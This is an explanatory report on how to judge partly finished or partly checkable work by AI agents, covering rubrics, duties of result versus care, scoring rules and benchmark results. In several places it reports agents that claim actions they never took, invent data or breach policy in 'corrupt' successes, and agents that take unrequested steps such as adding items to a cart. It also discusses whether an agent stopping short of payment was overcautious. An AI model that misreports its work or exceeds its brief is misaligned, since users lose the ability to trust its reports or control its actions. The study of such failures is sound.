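# Standards for judging partial completion of delegated AI agent tasks

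## Unfinished work and work that cannot be fully checked

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser, a file system or an email account, that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Delegating to an agent means handing it a whole task and receiving the result, much as a client does with a contractor. The result is often incomplete, and the person who receives it can often check only some of it. People who use agents, pay for their work or build them therefore need standards for judging what an agent delivered and how it did the work.

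*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find out which men's face wash GQ or Men's Health rates best and to buy it on Amazon. The *brief* is this instruction and any limits the user attaches to it, such as a maximum price. The *result* is what the task leaves behind, here an order or a filled cart in the user's Amazon account and a message naming the product. The *process* is how the agent worked, including the articles it read, the searches it ran, and anything it put in the cart and took out again. The *log* is the saved record of those actions and of what the agent saw after taking them, which for a web task means mostly screenshots. Research papers also call the log a trace, trajectory or transcript.

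To judge the run, somebody has to turn the brief into a *rubric*, a list of requirements that a judge can mark as met or not met. Each requirement is a *criterion* and usually carries points. The rubric for the face wash has three criteria: identify the product that the magazines recommend, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase as far as the payment step without going past it. The third criterion required a decision by the rubric's writer, because the brief said to buy the product. A person can mark the rubric, and a program that inspects the account can mark some of the criteria. For many tasks researchers use a *judge model*, a second language model that reads the log and marks each criterion. In this example the judge model took off a point because the agent had copied the brand name Cardon as "Caron".

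An agent's log may not match the result. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, an agent ends its run by telling the customer that it has booked the flight, but the result is whether a reservation exists in the booking database.

### Partly done and partly checkable

The work can be incomplete, and so can the evidence about the work. These are separate problems, and all four combinations occur.

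A task can be fully done and fully checkable. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a study of web agents, includes a run in which the agent had to put a phone and a set of pots in a shopping cart and then remove the phone. Anyone can check the result by looking at the cart. Partly done work can also be fully checkable. An annotator who worked with Rosset and colleagues describes an agent that had to list maps of Brooklyn neighbourhoods. It reached the right page of the transit authority's website and extracted the names, but finished without giving the user the list. The omission is clear from the agent's final message.

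A finished email may be only partly checkable. The sent folder shows that the agent wrote the message and sent it to the right person, but not whether the message was suitable. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, uses programs to check whatever they can and a judge model for questions such as whether an email suits its context. These questions account for 11.53% of the total score. If a user asks for a market survey of ten companies and gets seven, the work is only partly done, and the quality of the seven entries is only partly checkable because, as Anthropic notes, experts may disagree about whether research is comprehensive.

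People confuse unfinished work with work that cannot be fully checked when they fill a gap in the evidence with an assumption. The same annotator first gave credit to an agent that had listed the services available at several UPS pick-up points, because they sounded like normal UPS services. A second look showed that none of them appeared in any screenshot. The agent may have been right, but nothing in the log supported its list. The opposite mistake is to treat all unproven work as unfinished, which penalises an agent for the limits of its log.

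How much a judge can check depends on where it looks. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an agent that had to turn on "Do Not Disturb" on an Ubuntu computer and claimed to have done so. A judge model found nothing decisive in the agent's screenshots, then examined the live system and established that the agent had failed. *VeriCUA* (2026) explains more generally that screenshots omit any machine state that never appeared on screen, so a judge sometimes has to inspect the machine itself.

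Checking an agent's work takes time and skill. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, define a task's verifiability as the relative difficulty and cost of validating its outcome. Verifiability is high for a mathematical proof and low for open-ended research. Some criteria cannot be settled however carefully the judge looks. *Veritas* (2026), a system that generates checks for agent tasks, labels such a requirement "unchecked" rather than substituting another criterion. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a benchmark for agents that extend their own set of tools, has 99 tasks, of which only 51 have a deterministic check. The other tasks are excluded from the strict completion score, however long or plausible the agent's answer.

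### Result and process

The result alone is not enough to judge how well an agent worked, because a login page can stop a competent agent and a careless one can succeed by luck.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Good process** | The agent works competently and achieves what the brief asked for. | The agent works competently, but something outside its control blocks it, such as a missing password or a sold-out product. |
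| **Bad process** | The agent achieves what the brief asked for by luck or by a forbidden shortcut. | The agent makes avoidable mistakes and does not achieve what the brief asked for. |

A single pass mark records only the column, not the row. This loses information even in the top left cell, where the agent with the shopping cart took 13 actions to do a job that takes nine. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) scored 1,136 successful runs by coding agents on real software bugs. For each task, they merged several successful runs into a map of routes known to work. They then compared each run with a map made from other runs, and checked whether the agent had explored the code, changed it and tested the change in a sensible order. They rated only 20.2% of the successes "Ideal", which required at least 70 points out of 100, and 69.1% "Solid". The 70-point threshold is their own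 convention, so the exact shares matter less than the spread.

The top right cell covers competent work that is marked as a fail. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* describes a web agent, Fara, that was asked to book a rental property. It found the right property and reached the "Confirm and pay" page, then stopped because its developers had trained it not to enter personal and payment details. Fara failed under the standard score. The study adds a second score, "Safe Pass", for agents that correctly perform every step within their allowed scope. Whether Fara deserves a Safe Pass is debatable, because under the rules of Rosset and colleagues, stopping before a payment is correct only if the user has not authorised it.

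Rosset and colleagues score the process and the result separately, the process from 0 to 1 and the result as a yes or no. An agent that finds the right product but then meets a login page it has no password for keeps full credit for its process, while the result counts as a failure. A single score could reward effort that left the user with nothing, or penalise the agent for the login page. Across two agents and three sets of web tasks, the pass rate was 8 to 24 percentage points higher for process than for result. The gap was widest for GPT-5 on WebTailBench, where 63.5% of runs passed on process and 39.9% on result. Blocked agents probably explain only part of this gap. Elsewhere in the paper, a process score of 0.8 is enough for a pass, so an agent can pass on process despite making one mistake that spoils the result.

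Most of the recent research concerns the bottom left cell, where work passes despite a fault. Sahoo and colleagues call 10.7% of their successful coding runs a "Lucky Pass", meaning that the agent blindly repeated failed attempts, broke things it had already fixed, or never tested its work, but still ended with a patch that passed. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion* (a separate paper from the benchmark of the same name), studied simulated airline and retail customer service. They call a success "corrupt" if the agent breached company policy, misstated it, invented data, claimed actions it had not taken, ignored the customer's wishes or left a question unanswered. Depending on the model and the setting, between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke at least one procedural rule in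 48 of 58 customer-service runs that had a perfect score for the result.

The 10.7% and 83% figures differ largely because they rest on different definitions. A run is a Lucky Pass only if it scores low across the whole run, whereas a single misstatement makes a success corrupt. Cao and colleagues concede that their test treats all violations as equally serious. They used a judge model to find violations, and when they checked the 131 corrupt airline cases by hand, they confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. The figures show that a pass is weak evidence that the agent followed the rules, but none of them is a general rate of bad work.

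A fail mark is correct in the bottom right cell, but it covers very different failures. Pass/fail scoring gives the same zero to an agent that made no progress and to one that completed most of the task but missed a final verification step, which is why each task in *OSWorld 2.0* has 27 checkpoints on average. Near misses are common in long tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models on tasks that took almost an hour and a half per run, and many runs made real progress without finishing. Some ran out of time, and others stopped early because the agent had checked its own work poorly. A fail mark also doesn't show whether the agent caused damage. One agent in the study by Rosset and colleagues had to compare shipping options for a car part and added the part to the shopping cart, which nobody had asked for.

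### What the user, the buyer and the developer each need to know

Rosset and colleagues judge a result by asking whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, which is close to asking whether the user can rely on the work. They assume that such a user would accept a price rounded from $5.95 to $6 but not an unrequested warranty. The more serious error for a user is a false positive, where the judge passes work that a careful human would fail. On one set of 140 runs, their judge model passed only 1% of the runs that humans had failed, but it also failed about a third of the runs that humans had passed. That suits a user who would rather recheck sound work than rely on bad work, though a developer collecting successful runs as training material would lose many usable ones.

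The Remote Labor Index, a test made up of real freelance projects, judges work from the point of view of a buyer deciding whether to pay. Its main measure is whether a "reasonable client" would accept the work, in the words of Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the test. Human evaluators compare each delivery with one that a paid professional produced. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent, Fable 5, met that standard on 15.8% of projects. Finished work can still fail. When Scale AI analysed the failures of an earlier generation of agents in 2025, 45.6% fell short of professional quality, while 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with truncated videos or missing source files. Work can also look better than it is. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator alongside a malformed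 3D model, and a buyer would have noticed the problem only by opening the 3D file.

When nearly every project is rejected, the verdicts are of little use to developers for comparing or training agents. The Remote Labor Index therefore also has a relative score, which ranks agents by comparing their deliveries in pairs and so registers progress on projects that a client would still refuse. An automated judge can be good enough for this kind of ranking. The Center for AI Safety's judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as human evaluators did, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects where humans accepted 6.25%. Developers can use its ranking, but a buyer who relied on its acceptance decisions would pay for a good deal of unacceptable work.

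Developers who train agents have another reason to examine the steps within a run. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) points out that credit for intermediate steps provides feedback before a long run ends, while a single final score would give little information about which steps helped. Sahoo and colleagues note that developers commonly select training examples by whether the run passed, so they include runs that passed by luck along with sound ones. When Sahoo and colleagues ranked eight models by process quality instead of pass rate, some moved by as many as five places.

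The user, the buyer and the developer can judge the same run differently and all be right. When Fara stops at the payment page, the user can rely on the search and has only the payment left to make, provided that the agent does not claim to have booked the property. A buyer who agreed to pay for completed bookings has not received one and can reasonably withhold the fee. The developer who trained the agent to stop at that page has seen it behave as intended. People can also disagree about whether a test graded a run correctly. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a test after it found a loophole in an airline's policy and so reached a better solution for the customer than the test's expected solution, though an airline paying for the service might well have agreed with the failing grade.

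Every judge follows the same steps in the same order. The judge sets the criteria before looking at the work, measures how much of the result meets them, and decides how to handle any criteria that direct checks can't settle. The judge then uses the log to assess the agent's process against a standard, such as the reasonable care and skill legally required of service providers. Finally, the judge compares the agent's own report with the log before accepting the work, paying less for it, returning it or rejecting it.

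## Setting the standard of completion before the work begins

A user who waits to see the work before deciding what counts as complete may fit the standard to whatever the agent delivers. Seven company profiles can seem enough once they are on the screen, even if the user asked for ten. The user may also mark the agent down for leaving out something nobody asked for. Writing the criteria first guards against both mistakes. It also lets the user see which parts of the result nobody will be able to check, while there is still time to change the task.

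### Splitting a task until each part has a check

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose *contract-first decomposition*, a rule under which a user delegates a task only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the user keeps splitting the task into smaller ones until each can be verified with an available check, such as a formal proof or a unit test (a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the output with the correct answer). The rule is a design principle and has not yet been tested experimentally.

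Suppose a shop owner wants an agent to improve the checkout page of a website. "Improve" is too vague to verify. The owner could split the task into repairing a discount code that customers can't redeem, making the page load within two seconds, and rewriting the delivery instructions so that customers understand them. The owner can then check the code with a test purchase and the loading speed with a timer, but a person still has to read the instructions to judge whether they are clear.

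Four properties of a task determine what else the brief has to settle. One is verifiability. Tomašev and colleagues want each contract to pair every requirement with a way to verify it, and a brief can likewise name a check beside each requirement. If the available checks are poor, the user can ask for evidence that would improve them, such as a saved list of the agent's searches.

Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo the work's effects. An agent can redraft an email, but it can't take back one it has sent to a customer. The natural place to split a task is therefore just before an irreversible step, so that the agent prepares the email and the user approves it. If a reversible step fails, another agent can take over the work, but a failure in an irreversible and important step should end the run or bring in a person.

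Subjectivity is how much a task's success depends on preference. For a task such as designing a compelling logo, Tomašev and colleagues expect a person to supply the preferences and give feedback over several rounds. The brief should then name who decides and how many rounds there will be, because a criterion such as "the logo is compelling" hides the need for someone to choose.

Criticality is how severe the consequences would be if the work went wrong, and it determines how much checking is worthwhile. For critical tasks, Tomašev and colleagues recommend monitoring the process as well as inspecting the result. The user has to settle how often the agent reports and who may read the log before the work begins, because the system may not keep a log otherwise.

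Some parts of a task can't be checked, however finely the user divides them. A user can split "write a persuasive report" into length, structure and accurate citations, but a report can meet all three without persuading anyone. Tomašev and colleagues concede that people may disagree about subjective work even with a precise rubric, and may discover errors long after treating a task as complete.

Splitting also makes it possible for every part to pass while the whole fails. Hao, He and colleagues (2026), in *INTERLOCK*, a system that generates practice tasks for agents, give the example of an agent that books the right flight but never updates the schedule and budget that depend on it. In one of their test tasks, an agent had to plan four weeks of recovery for a business with supply problems. It brought a shipment forward and treated the earlier delivery as extra supply, so it allocated 970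 units of a component when only 770 were available. It also recorded a $6,800 charge for faster delivery as cash spent but left it out of its profit calculation. A brief for this kind of work needs criteria for the connections between the parts: each decision must rest on the right evidence, shared limits must hold across all decisions together, and every file that depends on a decision must reflect it.

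### Choosing between a duty of result and a duty of care and skill

For each part of the task, the user also has to decide whether the agent must succeed or only has to work competently. Contract law has a developed version of this choice, set out in article 5.1.4 of the *Principles of International Commercial Contracts*, model rules drafted by the intergovernmental institute UNIDROIT (2016). Under a *duty of result*, a party must achieve the promised outcome. Under a *duty of care and skill*, which UNIDROIT calls a duty of best efforts, a party must make the efforts of "a reasonable person of the same kind in the same circumstances". *Non-Performance (Breach) of Contracts* (Lando, 2004) gives the example of a doctor, who has performed the contract by treating the patient properly even if the patient is not cured, so the patient bears the risk that the treatment fails.

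The distinction comes from French law, which separates an obligation of result (*obligation de résultat*) from an obligation of means (*obligation de moyens*). Colson's *Le point sur les obligations de moyens et de résultat* (2024) traces it to a treatise René Demogue published in 1925. Legal scholars then used it to reconcile two articles of the Napoleonic Code. One article excused a party who had taken proper care, while the other excused only a party who could prove that an outside cause had prevented performance. The distinction spread through the civil law of continental Europe, according to the commentary on the contract principles of OHADAC, a project to harmonise business law in the Caribbean. Belgium wrote it into its new Civil Code, in a provision that took effect in 2023.

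The choice of duty decides who has to prove what. As Colson explains, a client who was promised a result only has to show that the result is missing, and the other side then has to prove an outside cause. A client who was promised care has to show that the other side fell short of what a prudent and reasonable person would have done. Likewise, if an agent owed a completed booking and there is no booking, the run has failed unless the log shows an outside cause, such as a hotel that closed its reservations. If the agent owed only a careful search, the user has to find a fault in the search. A user who accepts care and skill instead of a result should therefore insist on a log, because the user can't check the search for faults without one.

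One job can include both a duty to take care and a duty to achieve a result. Colson notes that a surgeon usually owes care, but a Belgian court treated operating on the correct knee as a duty of result. Lawyers can't promise to win a case, but they must meet filing deadlines. In both professions, the duty of result covers steps in which chance plays little part.

Article 5.1.5 lists four factors for deciding which duty applies: the way the contract expresses the obligation, the price and other terms, the risk normally involved in achieving the result, and the other party's ability to influence performance. In the last factor, the other party is the client or, when an agent does the work, the user. Colson illustrates this factor with transport contracts, where a carrier owes a result to a passive passenger but only care to one who takes an active part. UNIDROIT's list is open-ended, and Colson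 adds each side's ability to prove that the work was not done, a factor that matters for agents.

These rules do not bind an agent, which is not a party to any contract. The drafters also wrote them for international commerce and meant to exclude consumer transactions, according to the official comments in UNILEX's *Preamble (Purpose of the Principles)*. Users can still borrow the factors to sort the parts of a task.

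### A migration, a literature search and a negotiation

The table applies the four factors to three tasks a user might give an agent: moving a company's customer records to a new database, searching for published research on a medical question, and negotiating a price with a supplier.

| | Database migration | Literature search | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wording** | "Move every record" names an outcome. | "Look for relevant studies" names an activity. | "Try to get the price down" names an attempt. |
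| **Price and terms** | A fee due only on completion points to a result. | A budget of two hours points to care within that time. | A commission on savings rewards success without promising it. |
| **Normal risk** | Low, if the agent can rehearse on a copy. | High, because databases index some studies badly and others sit behind paywalls. | High, because the supplier can refuse. |
| **User's influence** | Small, once the user has given access. | Large, because the user decides what is relevant. | Large, because the user decides what to concede. |
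| **Main duty** | Result | Care and skill | Care and skill |

The migration is mostly a duty of result, because the agent can compare the two databases record by record and correct any difference. Damaged records are an exception. If an old entry has a birth date in the year 2091, the agent can't be sure of recovering the correct date, so it owes a careful attempt at repair. It does owe a complete list of the damaged records, because it can make the list without anyone else's help.

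No agent can promise to find every relevant study, so the user should judge a literature search by whether the agent chose sensible databases and search terms. The user can still judge several requirements by their results. Every study listed must exist and fall within the user's dates, and the agent must have searched any database the user named. A user who asks only for "a thorough search" loses these easy checks and has to argue about whether the search was thorough.

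In the negotiation, the agent owes the user competent bargaining but not a lower price. It must also stay strictly within the limits of its authority. If the user has set a ceiling of $10,000 and asked to approve any deal, the agent must not offer $10,500 or accept terms without approval, however stubborn the supplier is. The agent also owes the user a record of both sides' offers, which the user will need to judge the bargaining.

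A user can word a task so that the agent must achieve a particular result, but the wording doesn't change the risk that the agent will fall short. For example, a user may write "get the price below $9,000" and count anything else as a failure. That is a reasonable way to decide whether to pay a commission, but the user would learn little from it about how well the agent negotiated.

### Writing the criteria

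The rubric format that Hao and colleagues use is a practical model for recording these decisions. It puts criteria into weighted groups and labels each group critical, forbidden, material or supporting, according to the consequence at stake. The rubric's writer limits each criterion to a single statement and marks it as essential or supporting, and as something the agent must change or something it must preserve. The writer also names the file to inspect, the evidence for the requirement and the method of checking. A version for the database migration could look like this:

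| Group and weight | Criterion | Importance | Type | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records (critical, 5) | Every old record appears exactly once in the new database. | Essential | Change | Recalculate |
| | All dates use the new format. | Supporting | Change | Match text |
| Old database (forbidden, 3) | The old database is the same as before the run. | Essential | Preserve | Compare before and after |
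| Exceptions (material, 2) | If a record breaks the new system's rules, it appears in an exceptions list. | Supporting | Change | Recalculate |
| | The list gives a reason for each exception. | Supporting | Change | Read |

A user who writes down only the desired changes has no grounds to complain when the agent alters something else. That user also needs "preserve" criteria for what must stay the same and a separate criterion for each forbidden outcome. No one can list everything an agent might damage, but the user can list the few things whose loss would be serious, such as the only copy of the customer records.

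Hao and colleagues calculate the share of criteria met in each group, set it to zero if any essential criterion in the group fails, and use the weighted average of the groups as the score. Suppose the agent leaves out 200 records but formats the dates correctly, keeps the old database intact, and lists all the exceptions without giving reasons. The three groups score 0, 1 and 0.5, so the total is (5 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.4. Without the rule for essential criteria, the total would be 0.65. The score excludes any required change that was already in place when the agent started, so the agent gets no credit for work it didn't do.

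The format also lets one criterion depend on another. If the exceptions list is wrong, the agent gets no credit for the reasons attached to it. Hao and colleagues use this particularly for consistency checks, because two files can contain the same wrong figure.

Conditional requirements are harder to write. In the *INTERLOCK* format, they have four elements: the evidence that establishes the requirement, the set of items to consider, the condition that triggers it, and the outcome that must then hold. In a payroll task, for example, the agent had to go through every employee's adjustments and keep pending any refund that lacked the correct approval. On one attempt, it authorised a $35 refund using an approval meant for a correction to the employee's hours.

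The set of items to check has to come from the source material, not from the agent's own output. One task was to schedule training for six employees who were due for it. One attempt produced a schedule and a published list that matched each other, but both left out two of the six. A judge who checked only the rows in the schedule would not have noticed the missing employees.

*INTERLOCK*'s rubrics have no separate field for when an agent should stop and ask, but a user can add a requirement that the agent obtain approval before any step that would delete data, spend money or commit the user to something. This requirement would have settled whether Fara was right to stop at the payment page. Tomašev and colleagues warn against asking for approval too often, because people who receive constant requests begin to approve them without thinking. Approval is best kept for steps that are hard to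 undo and for facts that contradict the brief, such as recent orders on a customer account that the brief calls a duplicate.

Before handing over the task, the user can check that every original requirement became a criterion and that every criterion has a basis in the request or the files the agent can see. Hao and colleagues apply both checks to their own rubrics. The second check protects the agent from hidden requirements, which matters in their case because they don't show the agent the rubric. A user delegating real work can usually just include the criteria in the brief.

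### What the *INTERLOCK* experiments found

Hao and colleagues designed their rubrics for training agents and tested them for that purpose. They generated 3,278 tasks in 128 professional domains, with a median of 17 files and 30 criteria per task. Two Qwen3.6 language models each attempted every task five times, and a judge model marked the attempts. They then trained each Qwen model on 8,957 of its own attempts that had met every required criterion.

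Both models improved on three outside tests. On AutomationBench, which has 600 business software tasks and uses strict completion, one model's score rose from 14.33% to 18.33% and the other's from 9.00% to 13.50%. Scores on JobBench, a test of professional documents and analysis, rose by 3.20 to 6.64 points. On Harvey LAB, a set of legal tasks, the share of criteria met rose by about four percentage points. Hao and colleagues did not compare their rubrics with simpler ones, so the gains may come more from the variety of the tasks than from the format of the criteria. The experiments also do not show that a user who writes this kind of rubric will get better work from an agent on the next job.

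One comparison used two judges with the same underlying model and rubrics to select successful attempts for training. One judge read a fixed text version of the files before and after the run, while the other could open the files and write small programs to test them. Training on the text-only judge's selections left the AutomationBench score at 13.17%, slightly below where it started, while training on the other judge's selections raised it to 18.33%. The text-only judge's selections did improve results on the other tests, but by less. About 41% of the criteria called for recalculation, which is hard to do reliably by reading. Good criteria are evidently much less useful if the judge can't carry out the checks they call for, which supports the idea behind contract-first decomposition.

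A judge using a full rubric can still miss an error. In the payroll task, the judge passed one attempt on all 29 criteria, but Hao and colleagues later found that the agent had deducted tax at 19.5% instead of the required 22%. On a payment of $96, the employee would have received $77.28 instead of $74.88. Either no criterion covered the tax rate or the judge marked one wrongly. Language models had written the rubric, and machine-written rubrics have characteristic faults.

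### How much a brief needs to settle

Few people will write 30 criteria for an afternoon's work, often with good reason. Tomašev and colleagues accept that negotiating, specifying and verifying a task can take more effort than the task is worth. They propose a "complexity floor", below which short, predictable and unimportant tasks skip the procedure. Users also often discover what they want only when they see a first attempt. Someone who has never commissioned a logo may not know that they dislike serif lettering until the agent produces some. Commercial parties have the same difficulty. According to the comments in UNILEX, they sometimes leave terms open on purpose, especially in long contracts, and settle them as the work proceeds.

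This is a good argument against specifying every detail in advance, but a weak one against setting limits. A user can learn from a bad logo, whereas discovering a preference for keeping the old database is no help once the agent has deleted it. Even a short brief should therefore cover five things:

- what the agent must deliver and where, with one or two essential criteria
- anything the agent must not change, spend or disclose
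- the steps that need approval
- any part for which a competent attempt is enough
- what the agent should hand over if it can't finish, including a list of what is missing

Under article 6.1.3 of the UNIDROIT Principles, a client may by default refuse partial performance unless the client has no legitimate interest in refusing. A user who would be glad to have seven company profiles out of ten should tell the agent so before it starts. Otherwise, the agent may spend its remaining time on the three hardest companies and deliver nothing.

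Reasonable defaults can cover whatever the brief leaves out. If a contract doesn't specify the quality of the work, UNIDROIT requires it to be "reasonable and not less than average". It fills other gaps based on the parties' intentions and the contract's purpose. Earlier conversations count as evidence of those intentions. The UNILEX comments describe a publisher who commissions a book of "about 300 pages" after assuring the writer that the number is only a formality. When the writer delivers 500 pages, that assurance affects how to read the contract. A judge should treat messages the user sent before the brief the same way.

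If a term is still unclear, UNIDROIT prefers the reading that goes against the party who supplied it. In a delegated task that party is normally the user, so an agent that followed one sensible reading of a vague brief should not fail for missing another. This argument is weaker when the agent could easily have asked which reading the user meant. But Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents tend to accept requests they ought to question, which is a reason to invite questions in the brief.

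A user who expects to learn from the first attempt can ask for a draft that is easy to discard, then add criteria before the second. The new criteria apply only to the second attempt. If the user asked for a logo and decided on green after seeing a blue one, the blue logo still met the original brief.

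## Measuring how much of the result was delivered

After marking the criteria, the judge needs a rule for combining the marks. Depending on the rule, the same work can be rated a failure or three-quarters successful.

### The scoring rules

Suppose a rubric has n criteria. Criterion i is worth wᵢ points, and its mark bᵢ is 1 if the result meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

*Strict completion* counts the task as done only if every required criterion is met:

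S = 1 if every bᵢ = 1, and otherwise S = 0

The *weighted share* is the usual form of partial credit. It divides the points earned by the points available:

P = (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, combined the two. They tested agents on 175 tasks in a simulated software company and wanted to give credit for progress while strongly rewarding completion. Their mixed rule halves the weighted share and adds the other half only if the agent finishes the whole task:

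M = 0.5P + 0.5S

Imagine that a user asks an agent to remove duplicate entries from a sales spreadsheet, add monthly totals, draw a chart and email the file to a manager. The agent does everything except send the email. With four equal criteria, the scores are:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict completion** | One criterion is missing | 0 |
| **Weighted share** | 3 ÷ 4 | 0.75 |
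| **Mixed rule** | 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 | 0.375 |

Under the mixed rule, each of the first three criteria adds 0.125 and the last one adds 0.625. An unfinished task always scores below 0.5, even if little is missing.

Readers can easily mistake the mixed score for the amount of work done. In a later revision of their paper, Xu and colleagues give Gemini 2.5 Pro, their best model, a strict score of 30.3% and a mixed score of 39.3%. Rearranging the formula gives P = 2M − S, so the model earned 48.3% of the points on average. Most of that came from finished tasks. On unfinished tasks, the model earned an average of (P − S) ÷ (1 − S), or about 26% of the points.

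Some benchmarks use a pass mark instead. In *AgencyBench* (2026), an agent passes a task if it scores at least 60%. The sales spreadsheet would pass under this rule, and the pass rate would be the same if the agent had also emailed it.

The best rule for a single delivery depends on whether each part is useful without the rest. Seven company profiles out of ten are worth roughly seven-tenths of the full set, so the weighted share describes them well. A flight booking without payment isn't worth most of a completed booking, so strict completion describes it better. Either rule could suit the spreadsheet. A user who can send the email in a minute has nearly everything, but if the manager needed the figures for a meeting that has already happened, the work was useless. The mixed rule is harder to justify for a single delivery, because its 50% bonus is meant to reward agents and doesn't correspond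 to anything the user received.

### How current benchmarks report completion

*OSWorld 2.0* gives both a strict score and a weighted share. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts in an email account, charges on a bank website and employee details from an old report. Tasks have an average of 27.25 checkpoints. The benchmark scores these from the state of the files and websites at the end of the run, regardless of order, so that agents can take different valid routes. Judge models never decide more than half of any task's score.

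When the benchmark appeared in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had an average share of 54.8%. It therefore earned about 43% of the available credit on the tasks it didn't finish.

Long rubrics are likely to produce a wide gap between the strict completion rate and the average share of criteria met. If an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each criterion and its errors are independent, it will meet all the criteria 74% of the time on a six-item rubric, but only 25% of the time on a 27-item one. Its average share is 95% in both cases. Real errors are not independent. If Opus 4.8 had an independent 54.8% chance of meeting each of 27 checkpoints, it would almost never finish a task, but it finished about a fifth of them, so its errors must have been concentrated in some tasks. Length still matters a great deal. On tasks that take people more than 163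 minutes, strict completion fell to zero for every model that *OSWorld 2.0* plotted.

Scores have risen since June, though it is hard to say by exactly how much. The *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard hosted by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark, lists Claude Opus 5 with a strict score of 44.33% and a share of 77.67%. A second entry for the same model at the same effort setting lists 31.43% and 68.31%. Steel.dev, a website that tracks agent benchmarks, attributes the lower pair to Snorkel's own run. It also warns that the June and August releases differ in their tasks and grading, and that Anthropic modified both for its own test of Fable 5.1, which had a strict score of 41.7%. The lowest of these strict scores, 31.43%, is still well above June's 20.6%.

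The strict score and the share can rank agents differently. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher share than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). Extra effort can also raise the share without raising the strict score. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran at maximum effort instead of medium, its share rose from 33.9% to 41.5%, while its strict score fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, charts the strict score, whereas Steel.dev ranks agents by their share because strict scores are low and separate agents less well.

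Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Odysseys*, also report two scores, for 200 long web tasks based largely on people's real browsing histories. One task is to plan a trip to Japan for a Canadian living in the United States, including passport renewal, visa rules and travel insurance. Each task has between three and 12 criteria, with an average of 6.1. The two best models had these scores:

| Model | Average share of criteria met | Tasks with every criterion met |
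|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 68.9% | 44.5% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 55.4% | 33.5% |

Further down the ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only about seven percentage points ahead of the much smaller Qwen-3.5-9B in average score (49.8% against 42.6%), but it completed more than twice as many tasks (31.0% against 13.5%). A user who needs finished work would notice a much larger difference between the two models than the averages suggest.

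Jang and colleagues also tested whether marking separate criteria makes a judge model more accurate. People marked 120 of Opus 4.6's runs, and the researchers measured how closely a judge model agreed with them, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A judge that gave one verdict on each whole run scored 0.508. A judge that marked each criterion separately scored 0.788 on the individual criteria and 0.849 on whether a task had met them all. A rubric is therefore useful even to someone who only wants a yes or no. However, the comparison covers only one agent, and the two judges also used different instructions.

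The *Odysseys* judge looks at every screenshot and action from the run, and the human annotators marked whether the agent met each criterion at any point. Under that standard, an agent could get credit for putting the right pan in a shopping cart even if it later removed the pan. For most delegated work, the user needs the final state to be right, and a standard based on the final state would give that agent no credit.

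A benchmark score is also a weak predictor of how the next run will go. MacAgentBench has 676 tasks on Apple computers and can give partial credit to an agent that finishes three of four steps. According to Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026), the best agent solved 85.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 58.6% in all four. A user who wants to know how much of a particular task is complete has to grade what the agent delivered for that task.

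### When partial credit misleads

A weighted share can mislead if the weights are poorly chosen, and easy steps can end up with most of the weight. In one of the tasks set by Xu and colleagues, the agent had to copy the code of a database program called JanusGraph, build the program and start it as a server. Copying the code takes one command. If the three steps carried equal weight, an agent that only copied the code would score 0.33. If the rubric's writer split the copying into finding the code, downloading it and opening the folder, the same agent would complete three of the five steps and score 0.6. Strict completion would be 0 in both cases, because splitting a step doesn't change whether the agent has met every requirement.

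Xu and colleagues reduce this problem by giving each checkpoint points according to its importance. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, sets a minimum weight for the most important parts. In tasks given to the agent as a single request, the main decision and the required actions are together worth 50% to 60% of the score. A user can test a rubric by working out what an agent would score if it did only the easy steps. If the score is 0.6 and the user would consider the work useless, the weights are wrong.

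Loose criteria can also give credit for work that doesn't help the user. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the grading program checks only the places along the way, an agent can get credit for a driving route.

Marking criteria separately when they depend on one another causes a different error. Suppose an agent has to find the cheapest supplier of office chairs, copy the supplier's price into a report, calculate the annual cost and email the report. It picks the wrong supplier but does everything else correctly for that supplier. A judge who marks the four criteria separately would give it 0.75, even though the report is about the wrong company. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of web tasks, links dependent criteria much as *INTERLOCK* does, so picking the wrong supplier would reduce the whole score to 0.

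The score of 0 is right for the user, who can't use the report. It is less informative for a developer, because it counts one mistake four times and doesn't show that the agent can copy a price and multiply it. Scoring can also count a success twice. If one criterion requires the agent to identify the right chair and another requires that chair to be in the cart, an agent that fills the cart correctly gets credit twice for choosing the chair. A user can avoid both problems by writing one criterion for the outcome, such as "the report gives the annual cost of the cheapest chairs", and keeping the intermediate steps as notes on what went wrong.

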